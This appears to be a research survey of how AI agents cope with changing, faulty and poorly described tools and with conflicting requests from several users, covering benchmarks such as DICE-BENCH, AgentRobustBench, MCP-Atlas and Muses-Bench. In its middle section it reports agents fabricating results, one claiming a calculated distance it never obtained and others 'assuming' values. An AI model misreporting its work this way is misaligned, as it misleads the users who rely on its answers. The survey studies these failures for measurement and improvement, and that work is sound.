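The proposed remedy, *SchemaShield-Lite*, works without retraining the model:

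1. A validator checks the tool name, the required parameters and the structure of the call. If it finds no fault, the call goes ahead.
2. If the call names no tool, the model tries again to choose one from the tools on offer.
3. Once there is a definite tool, the model receives the conversation, a compact summary of the tool, its own faulty call and a list of the errors. It then writes one new call to that tool.

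On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, this raised accuracy under drift from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. In separate runs, a second attempt with the same prompt raised accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.7% on DICE-BENCH and from 59.0% to 61.0% on BFCL. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools gave 75.3% and 62.5%. The specific error messages therefore seem to account for most of the improvement.

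Repair did not break any call that was correct under drift, but the design almost guarantees this because the procedure only changes calls that the validator has rejected. Not all of the gain came from undoing drift. Of the additional correct calls, 10 of 29 on *DICE-BENCH* and 12 of 45 on BFCL were in examples that the model had already got wrong with the original interface.

The validator caught nearly all the errors that drift introduced. Among examples that were right before the changes and wrong after them, it missed 2 of 22 on DICE-BENCH and none of 45 on BFCL. Among all wrong calls under drift, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, it missed 22 of 85 and 11 of 84. The second pair of figures matters more to an operator, who has to deal with every wrong call. Some of these calls may have been harmless, because the scoring required an exact match. Chattopadhyay and colleagues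 inspected 13 calls that were still wrong after repair, made by three other models, and found that 11 differed from the expected call only in format or wording.

To find out which change did the damage, they applied each one separately to the 300 *DICE-BENCH* examples.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Parameters only | 76.7% | 76.0% |
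| One distractor tool only | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The distractor accounts for nearly the whole loss. The four "before" figures come from the same model and the same unchanged examples, yet they differ by up to one point because of random variation in the hosted model. The losses from changing descriptions and parameters are about that size, so they may also be random variation. The distractor's effect is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere, because every example originally had exactly one tool and the distractor gave the model a choice of tool for the first time. The researchers did not separate the three changes on BFCL, where the total loss was greater.

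How well the repair works also depends on the model. A larger Qwen model improved from 63.5% to 84.5% on the drifted BFCL examples, but Meta's Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama often named no tool, even on the second try, and the procedure recovered just one of its 11 drift errors. Drift lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and repair raised it to 86.0%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

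The researchers designed the changes themselves and checked them against 11 entries in the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services agents might call. Six entries matched the description or parameter changes, and three resembled the addition of distractors. The other two were larger restructurings that the test did not cover. These entries show that such changes occur, but a hand-picked sample of 11 cannot show how often each kind does, so an operator can't convert the measured losses into an expected loss per year.

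### Misleading labels and runtime errors

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults. It contains 3,522 altered tasks, made by changing 199 single-request tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways. Each alteration corresponds to a bug report from a software project or to a published finding. In one bug report, OpenAI's software for building agents froze when two MCP servers offered tools with the same name.

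The benchmark groups the alterations by the part of the exchange they disturb. The losses are approximate averages over 21 models, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Group | What changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, reworded requests and reworded descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 |
| Reward | Misleading labels about a tool's speed or cost | 40 |
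| Transition | The first tool call returns an error | 30 |

The small loss from rewording and the larger loss from competing tools both agree with the drift experiment. Descriptions become a serious problem when they mislead the model about which of several tools to use. In the reward group, the correct tool gets a misleading description and a wrong one gets a name ending in "_Fast" or "_Budget". Models often chose by the name, even when the description listed a higher cost. But a careful person might also choose wrongly when the correct tool has a misleading description, so the 40 points partly measure how confusing the test is.

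In the transition group, the harness intercepts the model's first tool call and returns a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server failure, garbled data or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The model then gets another turn and scores if it calls the correct tool again.

This rule mostly rewards persistence, which helps after a brief timeout. But an immediate retry after a rate limit may hit the limit again, and a refused login usually needs new credentials. A good score in this group is therefore evidence that an agent keeps trying, but not that it responds appropriately to each error.

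Larger models did better on clean tasks but not reliably after errors. LoopTool-32B, an open model trained for tool use, completed 77.9% of the clean tasks, compared with 71.4% for its 8-billion-parameter version. After a runtime error, the larger model completed about 38% and the smaller one about 42%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test, fell from 70.9% to about 43%. All the open models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

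### Training on clean tools and altered tools

Zhou and colleagues also tried to train an agent to cope, using a method from robotics called domain randomisation. An engineer training a robot in simulation can vary the friction, lighting and weight of objects so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has already met. The researchers took an existing reinforcement-learning recipe and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training tasks with altered ones, using the 16 alterations in the observation, action and reward groups. They left out runtime errors because these arise only when the model makes a call, so a fixed set of training examples cannot contain them.

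Four versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model show how much training matters. The third column below is the clean accuracy minus the published gap.

| Further training in tool use | Clean tasks | After a runtime error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Supervised, on clean tasks | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
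| Reinforcement learning, on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Training on the altered tasks left a gap for runtime errors about 27% smaller than reinforcement learning on clean tasks did, although the training included no such errors. Training on clean tasks had widened the gap, while training on altered tasks left it roughly where it had been before any training in tool use. Training on altered tasks also cut the loss from misleading labels from 45.0 to 33.1 points, but it did not help with tools that had duplicate names.

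The failures suggest that the model trained on altered tasks improved more by learning to try again than by learning to fix its mistakes. The model trained on clean tasks failed 808 of the 1,194 tasks with runtime errors. In 47% of these failures, it made no second call and often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and the user should try later. The model trained on altered tasks failed 702 tasks and made no second call in 34% of those failures. It made slightly more wrong second calls, about 462 compared with 428.

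Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example transcripts, left the agent almost unable to recover from an error. To study why, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks in the simulated map service, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning, and tested both versions on changed tools. Both had nearly perfect scores when the tools stayed the same.

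One test changed the distance tool's required setting from `mode=2` to `mode=3`, and calls with the old value returned an error message containing the new one. The agent trained with reinforcement learning repeated its call with the new value. The supervised agent invented an explanation of what mode 3 meant and looked up an unrelated telephone number.

In another test, the distance tool was unavailable and had no substitute. The supervised agent stated that it had calculated the distance as 10,343.2 metres. The agent trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged the failure, sometimes refused to answer, and at other times "assumed" a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, since every training task had an answer and an agent that refused could never earn a full reward.

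Both agents did badly when a tool returned an empty result. They also failed when the researchers reversed the dependency between two tools, because they kept following the order from training even though the documentation stated the new one.

The comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning is the better method. The supervised examples contained only successful calls, while the reinforcement learning agent could make mistakes during training and receive error codes. This exposure to errors may explain the difference. The researchers tested this by replacing 30% of the supervised examples with disturbed ones, including renamed tools, errors followed by a correct recovery, and failures followed by a refusal. The first three rows below give the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the original tools. The last gives the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused.

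| Test | Before training | Clean examples | With disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description contradicts a familiar name | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Only suitable tool has failed | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Supervised training can produce a fairly robust agent if the examples include failures. The agent still followed messages that named a replacement tool, so it does not seem to have learned to refuse whenever it sees an error.

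However, the training examples were similar in kind to the tests. An agent trained only on recoverable errors refused just 1.7% of the impossible tasks. Training only on impossible tasks raised refusals to 99.2% but left large losses in the other tests. Developers who use this method have to anticipate the kinds of failure an agent will meet.

These tests used a small artificial service. To check whether that mattered, Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with the driving-distance service of Amap, a Chinese mapping company, and retrained both agents on its responses. As before, the supervised agent ignored corrections, both agents struggled with empty results, and neither refused reliably. This makes it less likely that the simulated responses caused the failures. But only one tool was live, and the researchers still introduced the faults themselves, so the experiment did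 not test the agents on changes that a real service's owner had made.

### Faults without an error message

Agents need some sign that something went wrong before they can retry, repair or refuse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Accepted but Wrong* that Obada Kraishan injected faults of known types into agents' tools and found that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. They also cite *Bench2Robust*, which adds failures to existing agent benchmarks, including some that leave the agent no way to succeed.

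Chen and colleagues measured silent faults in code. They collected 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite, and built 73 tasks around them. In most tasks, an update has broken a small business program, a language model repairs it, and a check determines whether the repair is released.

Adding 0.1 ten times with Python's `sum` function gives 0.9999999999999999 in older versions and 1.0 in version 3.12. The new result is more accurate, but if a company needs its totals to match a ledger that the old version produced, a program that uses the new function is wrong and raises no error. A test that adds 2 and 3 will not reveal the problem.

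In the main experiment, the models built each repair from a fixed menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and test it against requirements that the models never saw. The check ran each repair on a few inputs and tested whether the outputs met the stated requirements. With typical inputs, it let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input written from the release note, which describes the change, cut this to 6.5%. The check blocked only 1% of correct repairs in either case.

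For changes that raise no error, the share released fell from 57.1% to 8.0%. An earlier, smaller study by the same group tried a weaker check, of the kind a validator applies to a tool call. It confirmed only that the program ran and that its output had the right form, and it released about 80% of wrong repairs.

These percentages depend on which wrong repairs are among the candidates. When the researchers added many more fragments, 27.8% of wrong repairs passed on typical inputs, and the extra input reduced this to 4.5%. They then added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs, and 16.8% of those still passed with the extra input. Most of the ones that passed were wrong only near a limit or in a part of the changed range that the single extra input did not test.

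A last experiment let models write whole programs. The table covers only wrong programs that ran without an error on a typical input.

| Model | Released with typical inputs | Released with the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote far fewer wrong programs than the other two, but the extra input exposed a much smaller share of them. The comparison rests on only 23 wrong programs, so it is weak evidence that a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

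A model can supply the extra inputs. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three per task from the release note, the stated requirements and one typical example, without seeing the program. With these inputs, the check released 7.0% of wrong repairs on the original menu, almost as few as with the researchers' own input. When the researchers kept only the inputs for which the model judged that the old output was still required, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model tended to mark the most revealing inputs as no longer relevant.

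The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software, so no model had to judge what was correct. An agent that calls somebody else's MCP server may have neither a release note nor access to the old version. Chen and colleagues did not test web services, for which an operator would have to save known requests and answers before the service changes. This works only for answers that should stay the same, such as the coordinates of a building, and not for a price or a stock level.

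### Repetition, rephrasing and faults together

The experiments so far mostly introduce one kind of disturbance at a time. In use, a customer may phrase a request oddly on the same day that a payment service is failing. Rabanser and colleagues also score each kind of disturbance separately. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines disturbances in a single measure:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with requests altered at level ε and tool faults at level λ

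Here k is the number of attempts that must all succeed. At ε = 0 the agent gets the original request. At ε = 0.1 the test replaces words with synonyms and changes date formats or the order of the conditions, and at ε = 0.2 it also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and includes corrections partway through. The level λ sets how often tool calls fail, and at λ = 0.2, 15–20% of calls are meant to fail. The faults include timeouts, rate limits, and incomplete or outdated data.

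A program checks the final state, as in *τ-bench*. Two wordings of a request to book a meeting should therefore lead to the same booking, even if the agent makes different calls.

The combined measure can be much lower than any of its parts. Suppose an agent always succeeds under normal conditions, 92% of the time with reworded requests, and 90% of the time with tool faults. If the two disturbances act independently and all tasks are equally hard, the agent succeeds 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83% of the time, when both occur, and twice in a row about 69% of the time. If rewording also makes the agent worse at recovering from faults, the true rates are lower still, and testing each disturbance separately would not reveal this.

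Gupta tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with k = 2. Both models have long been superseded, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Averaged over runs with and without tool faults, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% at ε = 0.2.

A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults. A more elaborate agent, which also critiques its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but the evidence is weak. At ε = 0.2, the simple agent succeeded in 72 of 80 runs (90.0%) and the more elaborate agent in 69 of 80 (86.3%).

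Larger samples quickly become expensive because the numbers of tasks, levels and attempts multiply. Running the 165 original *τ-bench* tasks with three levels of rewording, two levels of faults and eight attempts at each combination would require 7,920 conversations. At about 61 cents per conversation, the price in the original shop test, this would cost roughly $4,800 for one agent.

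## How well test tools represent real tool collections

A collection of tools can be hard to use even if every tool works and never changes. The agent has to find the right tool among many, distinguish between tools with similar descriptions, and carry results from one service to another. Benchmarks test these skills on small collections that researchers select, often because the tools run reliably. The more closely these tools resemble the ones agents use at work, the better the scores predict performance there.

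### One request and twelve tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. In one task, a user researching how well advertising works wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, and the start date and locality of their own company's most engaging campaign between 2015 and 2023.

The harness gives the model 12 tools, none of which is named in the request. Three are enough: one finds research papers, one searches the company's workspace in Notion (an application for notes and databases), and one queries a database there. The designers added the other nine as distractors, including three more Notion tools, three for the messaging service Slack, and one that reads a knowledge graph (a store of facts).

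Scale Labs, the research group of the company behind the benchmark, published two models' answers to this task. GLM-4.5 found the paper, then searched the knowledge graph for the campaign. The graph held only information about a construction company, so the model told the user it couldn't find any campaign data. GPT-5 queried the Notion database and found three campaigns tied at an engagement rate of 15%.

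A judge model compares each answer with a list of claims, five in this case. The judge gives each claim 1 if the answer covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all, and an answer passes if its average is at least 0.75. GLM-4.5 scored 0.4 and GPT-5 scored 1.

### What makes a collection hard

An average *MCP-Atlas* task offers about 15 tools and needs four of them, so the model can read every description before it chooses. Larger collections require a search first. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives agents access to 527 tools on 70 servers. The agent describes what it needs, and a program compares that text with every server and tool description and returns the five best matches. The agent may therefore never see a useful tool that is poorly described.

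Such retrieval errors caused nearly half of the failures in *LiveMCPBench*. In *MCP-Atlas*, choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of only 9.0% of the failures that a judge model diagnosed, while stopping too early caused 18.7%. The tests used different models and failure categories, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a short list removes most of the difficulty of finding the right tool, and an agent that does well with 15 tools might do much worse with 500.

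Overlapping descriptions make it harder to choose the right tool from a collection of any size. *MCP-Atlas* has three servers for web search and two for weather. In the interface-drift experiment described earlier, even one distractor lowered a small model's accuracy.

Many requests also need a chain of calls, each using the result of the one before. If each call succeeds 95% of the time and the agent never corrects an error, a chain of ten calls succeeds only 60% of the time. In *MCP-Atlas*, 98.6% of tasks need at least two servers, and the reference solutions average 9.8 steps.

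*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 600 queries by the number of servers and the pattern of calls they require. GPT-4o, in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, answered 47% of the queries that needed one call to one server and 9% of those that needed a sequence of calls across several. Claude Sonnet 4, using its built-in format for tool calls, fell less, from 61% to 54%. Queries involving several servers also came with up to about 128 tools, so the drop reflects both longer chains of calls and a larger choice of tools.

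An agent can usually repeat a look-up without harm, but writing to a database is riskier because each write changes what every later call will find. MCP servers can attach safety annotations to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and a harness can use these labels to decide which calls to run immediately and which to show to a person first. The annotations are optional, so a server's owner may leave them out.

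In *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, Schlapbach (2026) argues that tool descriptions should also state how a tool can fail and which other tools it depends on. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally.

### The same functions as ten tools or one

A server's developer also decides how finely to divide its functions. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with simulated servers in nine fields, including farming, healthcare and smart homes. Each server offered the same functions at four levels of detail.

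In one scenario, a user wants to prepare a house for the night by locking the doors, turning on the cameras, checking a sensor and setting up an alarm rule. The expected solution takes eight calls with eight single-purpose tools, and three calls with four broader tools, such as one that sets the mode of a whole room. It takes five calls with two tools, one for reading and one for making changes, and also five with a single tool for everything. In the last two cases, the model has to specify the operation as an argument.

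Nine models that can run locally, with 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters, were each tested on 81 scenarios three times at every level.

| Tools on offer | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models completed the most tasks with four tools, but this doesn't show that four is the best number in general. In the night scenario, the four-tool version also needed the fewest calls, so shorter chains may explain part of the advantage. The argument scores are hard to compare because each level requires different arguments. With 8–10 tools, models completed 42% of tasks but got only 20% of arguments right, so the completion check must have accepted many runs that did not match the expected solution.

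The experiment by Paschalides and colleagues supports the conclusion that the same model can do noticeably better or worse on the same functions depending on how a developer packages them. It gives weaker support to their broader conclusion that interface design can matter more than model size. Their evidence is that the 3.2-billion-parameter model at its best level beat the 20.9-billion-parameter model at a worse level. But the smaller model also won when both had four tools, by 61% to 44%. The larger model often wrote malformed calls, and more than half of its runs ended in an error. The experiment did not include any of the largest models, which may be less sensitive to packaging.

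### How benchmarks choose their tools

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) picked 11 servers for *MCP-Universe*, covering uses such as maps, finance and 3D design. They wrote the tasks by hand and discarded any that a model could easily complete without the servers or consistently solve with them within five tries. The other benchmarks filtered their servers in different ways.

| Benchmark | Selected from | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Main exclusions |
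|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Universe* | Hand-picked | 11 | 133 | 231 | Tasks that models found easy |
| *LiveMCPBench* | 5,588 marketplace listings | 70 | 527 | 95 | Servers that need an access key, poor implementations |
| *MCP-AgentBench* | 369 candidates | 33 | 188 | 600 | Unstable servers, stored state, output other than text |
| *MCP-Atlas* | Hand-picked | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | Unstable or poorly documented servers |

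Guo and colleagues left out servers that hold state from one query to the next because using them would have meant setting up the starting state, tracking the changes and undoing them after every query. This excludes tools like the shop's exchange tool in *τ-bench*, where the first call changed the order's status and made a second call fail.

These choices have a large effect on scores. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 29.4% of the tasks in *MCP-Universe*, 58.0% in *MCP-AgentBench* and 79.0% in *LiveMCPBench*, although all three use real MCP servers. The ranking of models also changes. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on *MCP-Universe* (43.7% to 29.4%) but lower on *LiveMCPBench* (52.6% to 79.0%). All these scores are from 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform. Scale Labs publishes more recent results for *MCP-Atlas*, with 95% confidence intervals.

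| Model | *MCP-Atlas* tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% ± 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 84.5% ± 2.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% ± 2.4 |

The list has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Gaps of two or three points at the top mean little, because when Bandi and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, a model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge.

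Training on similar tasks can also raise a score. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 tool-use tasks from Scale, and its pass rate on *MCP-Atlas* rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. A gain on one benchmark does not show how well the model would handle a very different collection of tools.

### A random draw from the registry

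None of these benchmarks shows what the servers it left out are like. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) studied a random sample of servers from the official MCP registry, a public list of servers that developers submit. The registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August.

Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. A program made one attempt to start each server, complete the opening exchange of messages, fetch the list of tools and check their definitions. It supplied no passwords or keys and made no repairs.

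| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server ran | 195 | 48.8% |
| Opening exchange failed | 150 | 37.5% |
| Server needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package was unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The same program started 16 of 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, or 66.7%. Afsar takes the 17.9-point difference between this and the 48.8% figure as the size of the selection effect. But with only 24 servers, the 66.7% has a standard error of almost 10 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or twice as large. The 48.8% is more precise, though it counts servers with a temporary fault as failures.

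The servers that ran offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal error in its schema, the formal definition of its parameters. Malformed definitions therefore seem to be rare among working servers, but valid definitions can still be unhelpful. Li (2026), in *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, graded servers with his own program, and 11 of the 36 got a D or an F, mostly because their parameters had no descriptions. The program does not run an agent, so the grades don't measure how many calls would fail because of poor definitions.

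Safety annotations were missing from 58.8% of the randomly drawn tools and 41.5% of the hand-picked ones. A harness that relied on these annotations to protect a company's data would therefore lack them for more than half of the randomly drawn tools.

The percentages are less certain than one would expect from the number of tools, because the 194 running servers with at least one tool had either all of their tools labelled (72 servers) or none (122 servers). One server has 300 tools, so its owner's decision whether to label them changes the overall figure by about 11 points. The figure for the hand-picked sample comes from only 16 servers.

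The sample also covers a shrinking part of the registry. Packages of this type made up 30.7% of all servers in August, while 49.7% were available only as hosted services. The owner of a hosted service can change it without the user installing anything, so the sample excluded the kind of server most exposed to unannounced changes.

### How selection changes a score

Leaving out a kind of server affects a benchmark the same way as leaving out a type of request. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of tasks with servers the benchmark would accept and 60% of tasks with other servers, and its work is split evenly between the two. Its real success rate is 72.5%, so the benchmark overstates it by 12.5 points.

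The registry study doesn't show how much of an agent's real work depends on servers that a benchmark would reject, because agents don't use servers at random. Someone setting up an agent will normally notice that a server doesn't start and choose another, so deployed agents would never use most of the 150 failed servers. A random sample also gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server that thousands of companies depend on.

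Leaving out servers that need credentials is probably more serious. *LiveMCPBench* excludes them so that other researchers can run the test without collecting keys. But a company has the keys to its own customer database, and its agent may use that database all day. The same goes for servers that hold state, since an agent can't change bookings without a server that stores them.

Choosing difficult tasks, by contrast, lowers the score. Luo and colleagues removed tasks that models found easy, so a score on *MCP-Universe* probably understates how well an agent would do on a normal mix of requests. Readers need to know what a benchmark's designers removed to tell whether its score is too high or too low for a particular use.

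### Tool descriptions in benchmarks and on real servers

Afsar also compared the tool descriptions on real servers with those in two other tests of tool use, BFCL and UltraTool. He first removed exact repeats, which had the same name and description as another tool. He then counted a tool as a near-duplicate if its wording was at least 0.70 similar to another tool's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Tool records | Exact repeats | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates among distinct tools |
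|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2,756 | 2.8% |
| BFCL | 8,726 | 68.8% | 2,724 | 16.7% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 2,032 | 0.3% |

A benchmark that uses one tool in many tasks will naturally contain exact repeats, so its number of records can overstate its variety. BFCL's 8,726 records contain fewer distinct tools than the 195 real servers do.

Almost all of the near-duplicates in BFCL matched a tool in another task, so they mostly repeat test material. On real servers, every near-duplicate matched a tool on the same server, where a developer might offer similar tools to list, fetch and create one kind of record. An agent connected to that server has to choose between them. UltraTool had even fewer near-duplicates than the real servers, so BFCL's repetition is not typical of all artificial collections.

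Afsar found no near-duplicates between different real servers, but this is weak evidence about the registry as a whole. His method compares words, so two weather services with differently worded descriptions count as unrelated even if they do the same job. The sample would also miss most pairs of copies. If a sampled server had one near-copy among the 7,258 candidates, the chance that the sample also included that copy was only about 5.5%.

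### Repeatable scoring and its cost

Designers have good reasons to select their tools. A test needs an answer known to be right, and writing and checking one *MCP-Atlas* task took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work. That work is wasted if the tools disappear, and Mo and colleagues cite a finding that 55.6% of the web services in *ToolBench*, an older benchmark, are no longer available.

Selection also lets researchers reset the test environment safely. Bandi and colleagues run each server in a container, an isolated software package with a fixed version, and restart it between tasks. If an agent deletes a file in one task, the file is back in place for the next, and no real customer has lost anything. Tests on a company's live systems would not protect files or customers in this way.

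Even this control is incomplete, because many of the servers pass requests on to live services. Bandi and colleagues expect a few tasks to become impossible or trivial as those services change. Luo and colleagues allow answers to change and write programs that look up the correct answer when the test runs. More than half of the 84 checking programs in *MCP-Universe* work this way.

Designers can include stored state and still get repeatable results. *MCP-Atlas* includes databases and file systems and fills them with fixed data before each run. But it scores only the final answer, so an agent that gave the right campaign date but altered a record would still pass. The database comparison in *τ-bench* would catch the altered record, but its tools are simulated. Checking the final state of real servers would address both problems but would require more work for every task.

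The harness can also make a test less realistic. In April 2026 Scale Labs changed the judge for *MCP-Atlas*, replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, and began retrying calls after temporary tool errors. The published pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. Several things changed at once, perhaps including the model's reasoning setting, so the effect of the retries alone is unknown. Retries make the comparison between models fairer, because a brief outage no longer lowers the score of the model that encounters it. But a company whose harness doesn't retry failed calls should expect a lower success rate than the leaderboard shows.

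## Conflicting requests from several users

Most of the tests described so far give an agent one person to serve. But a company may put a single agent in a team's shared workspace, where a manager and an engineer can make incompatible requests. Both are principals, people whose instructions and interests the agent should serve. Even if the agent understands both requests and has working tools for each, it still needs a way to decide whose request prevails and what each person may learn about the other.

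An agent can deal with several people and still have only one principal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that act on one person's behalf, for instance in negotiating with a vendor. The assistant in *MuPPET* (2026) joins a group chat but belongs to one of its members. It is clear whom such an agent should serve, though it may have difficulty keeping that person's secrets, whereas a shared agent has no single principal to serve by default.

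### One user role for several people

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace part of the difficulty to training. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples that pair a prompt x with one good response y. In preference training, the developer fits a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good a response is, to people's comparisons of responses. The reward has no separate terms for different people, so a response that helps the manager and harms the engineer still gets one score.

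Chat formats have the same gap. Chat models receive messages labelled by role, typically one role for the developer's instructions, one for the user and one for the model's replies. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate roles for different end users. The harness therefore has to combine the manager's and the engineer's messages into one user message, with their names in the text. The engineer can then type a line that looks as if the manager wrote it, unless the harness guards against this.

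Without further instructions, the order of the messages may settle a conflict. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's published rules for its models, all end users share the user role, and a later message overrides a conflicting earlier one of the same rank. The later request therefore prevails if the manager and the engineer write separately, but the rule can't resolve the conflict if the harness merges their requests into one message. A developer can rank the two people in a higher-level message, but the model still has to read the names to apply that ranking.

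In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were organised around one person and came to involve others. Some of those others never use the assistant, such as people whose speech a home device picks up. They call the design around one person the single-user assumption.

### A weighted sum and two kinds of rule

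Yang and colleagues write the choice facing a shared agent as

maximise Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ) over all actions a in F(C_share, Π)

Uᵢ measures how well action a serves user i, given that user's private information Cᵢ and level of authority pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the priority the operator gives the user. Π is the written policy, C_share is the information open to everyone, and F is the set of actions the policy allows. The policy has two kinds of rule. Precedence rules say that the agent may not satisfy a lower-ranking request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranking one, and access rules determine who may receive which information.

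Suppose a manager asks the agent to postpone tonight's software release and mentions in confidence that a large client is about to cancel. An engineer asks the agent to go ahead with the release. The policy gives precedence to the manager and allows only managers to receive news about clients. The comparison below of four possible actions uses invented utilities from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.6 for the manager and 0.4 for the engineer.

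| Action | Manager | Engineer | Weighted sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the release and do nothing else | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Postpone it and send the engineer a list of remaining faults | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Go ahead with the release | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | No (precedence) |
| Postpone it, send the list and explain about the client | 7 | 9 | 7.8 | No (access) |

Telling the engineer about the client has the highest weighted sum. The access rule excludes that action and the precedence rule excludes the release, so the agent should postpone the release and send the list. It refuses the engineer's main request but still gives the engineer the help that the rules allow.

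If the manager's weight were above 5/6, the sum would favour the same action without any rules. But then the manager's mild preferences would also outweigh the engineer's strong ones in decisions where no rule applies.

The agent in this example knows how much each person values each outcome. In practice, an agent has to ask or infer this, and people can exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs while learning what those payoffs are. The paper points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such an agent. Under Gibbard's theorem, for example, any deterministic way of choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

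In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a way around the theorem. People first do some of the work themselves, and the agent infers their preferences from what they do. If they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, they lose more than they gain by misleading the agent.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the weights, utilities and rules in advance. Their benchmark, *Muses-Bench*, therefore measures whether a model follows a stated policy, not whether it can discover what people want or find a fair compromise.

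### Choosing and carrying out instructions

*Muses-Bench* first appeared in April 2026, and the revised version covers 26 models. Its three scenarios, all set in invented companies, are conflicting instructions, access to protected information, and scheduling meetings. The table gives the main scores, out of 100, for six of the models.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
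|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
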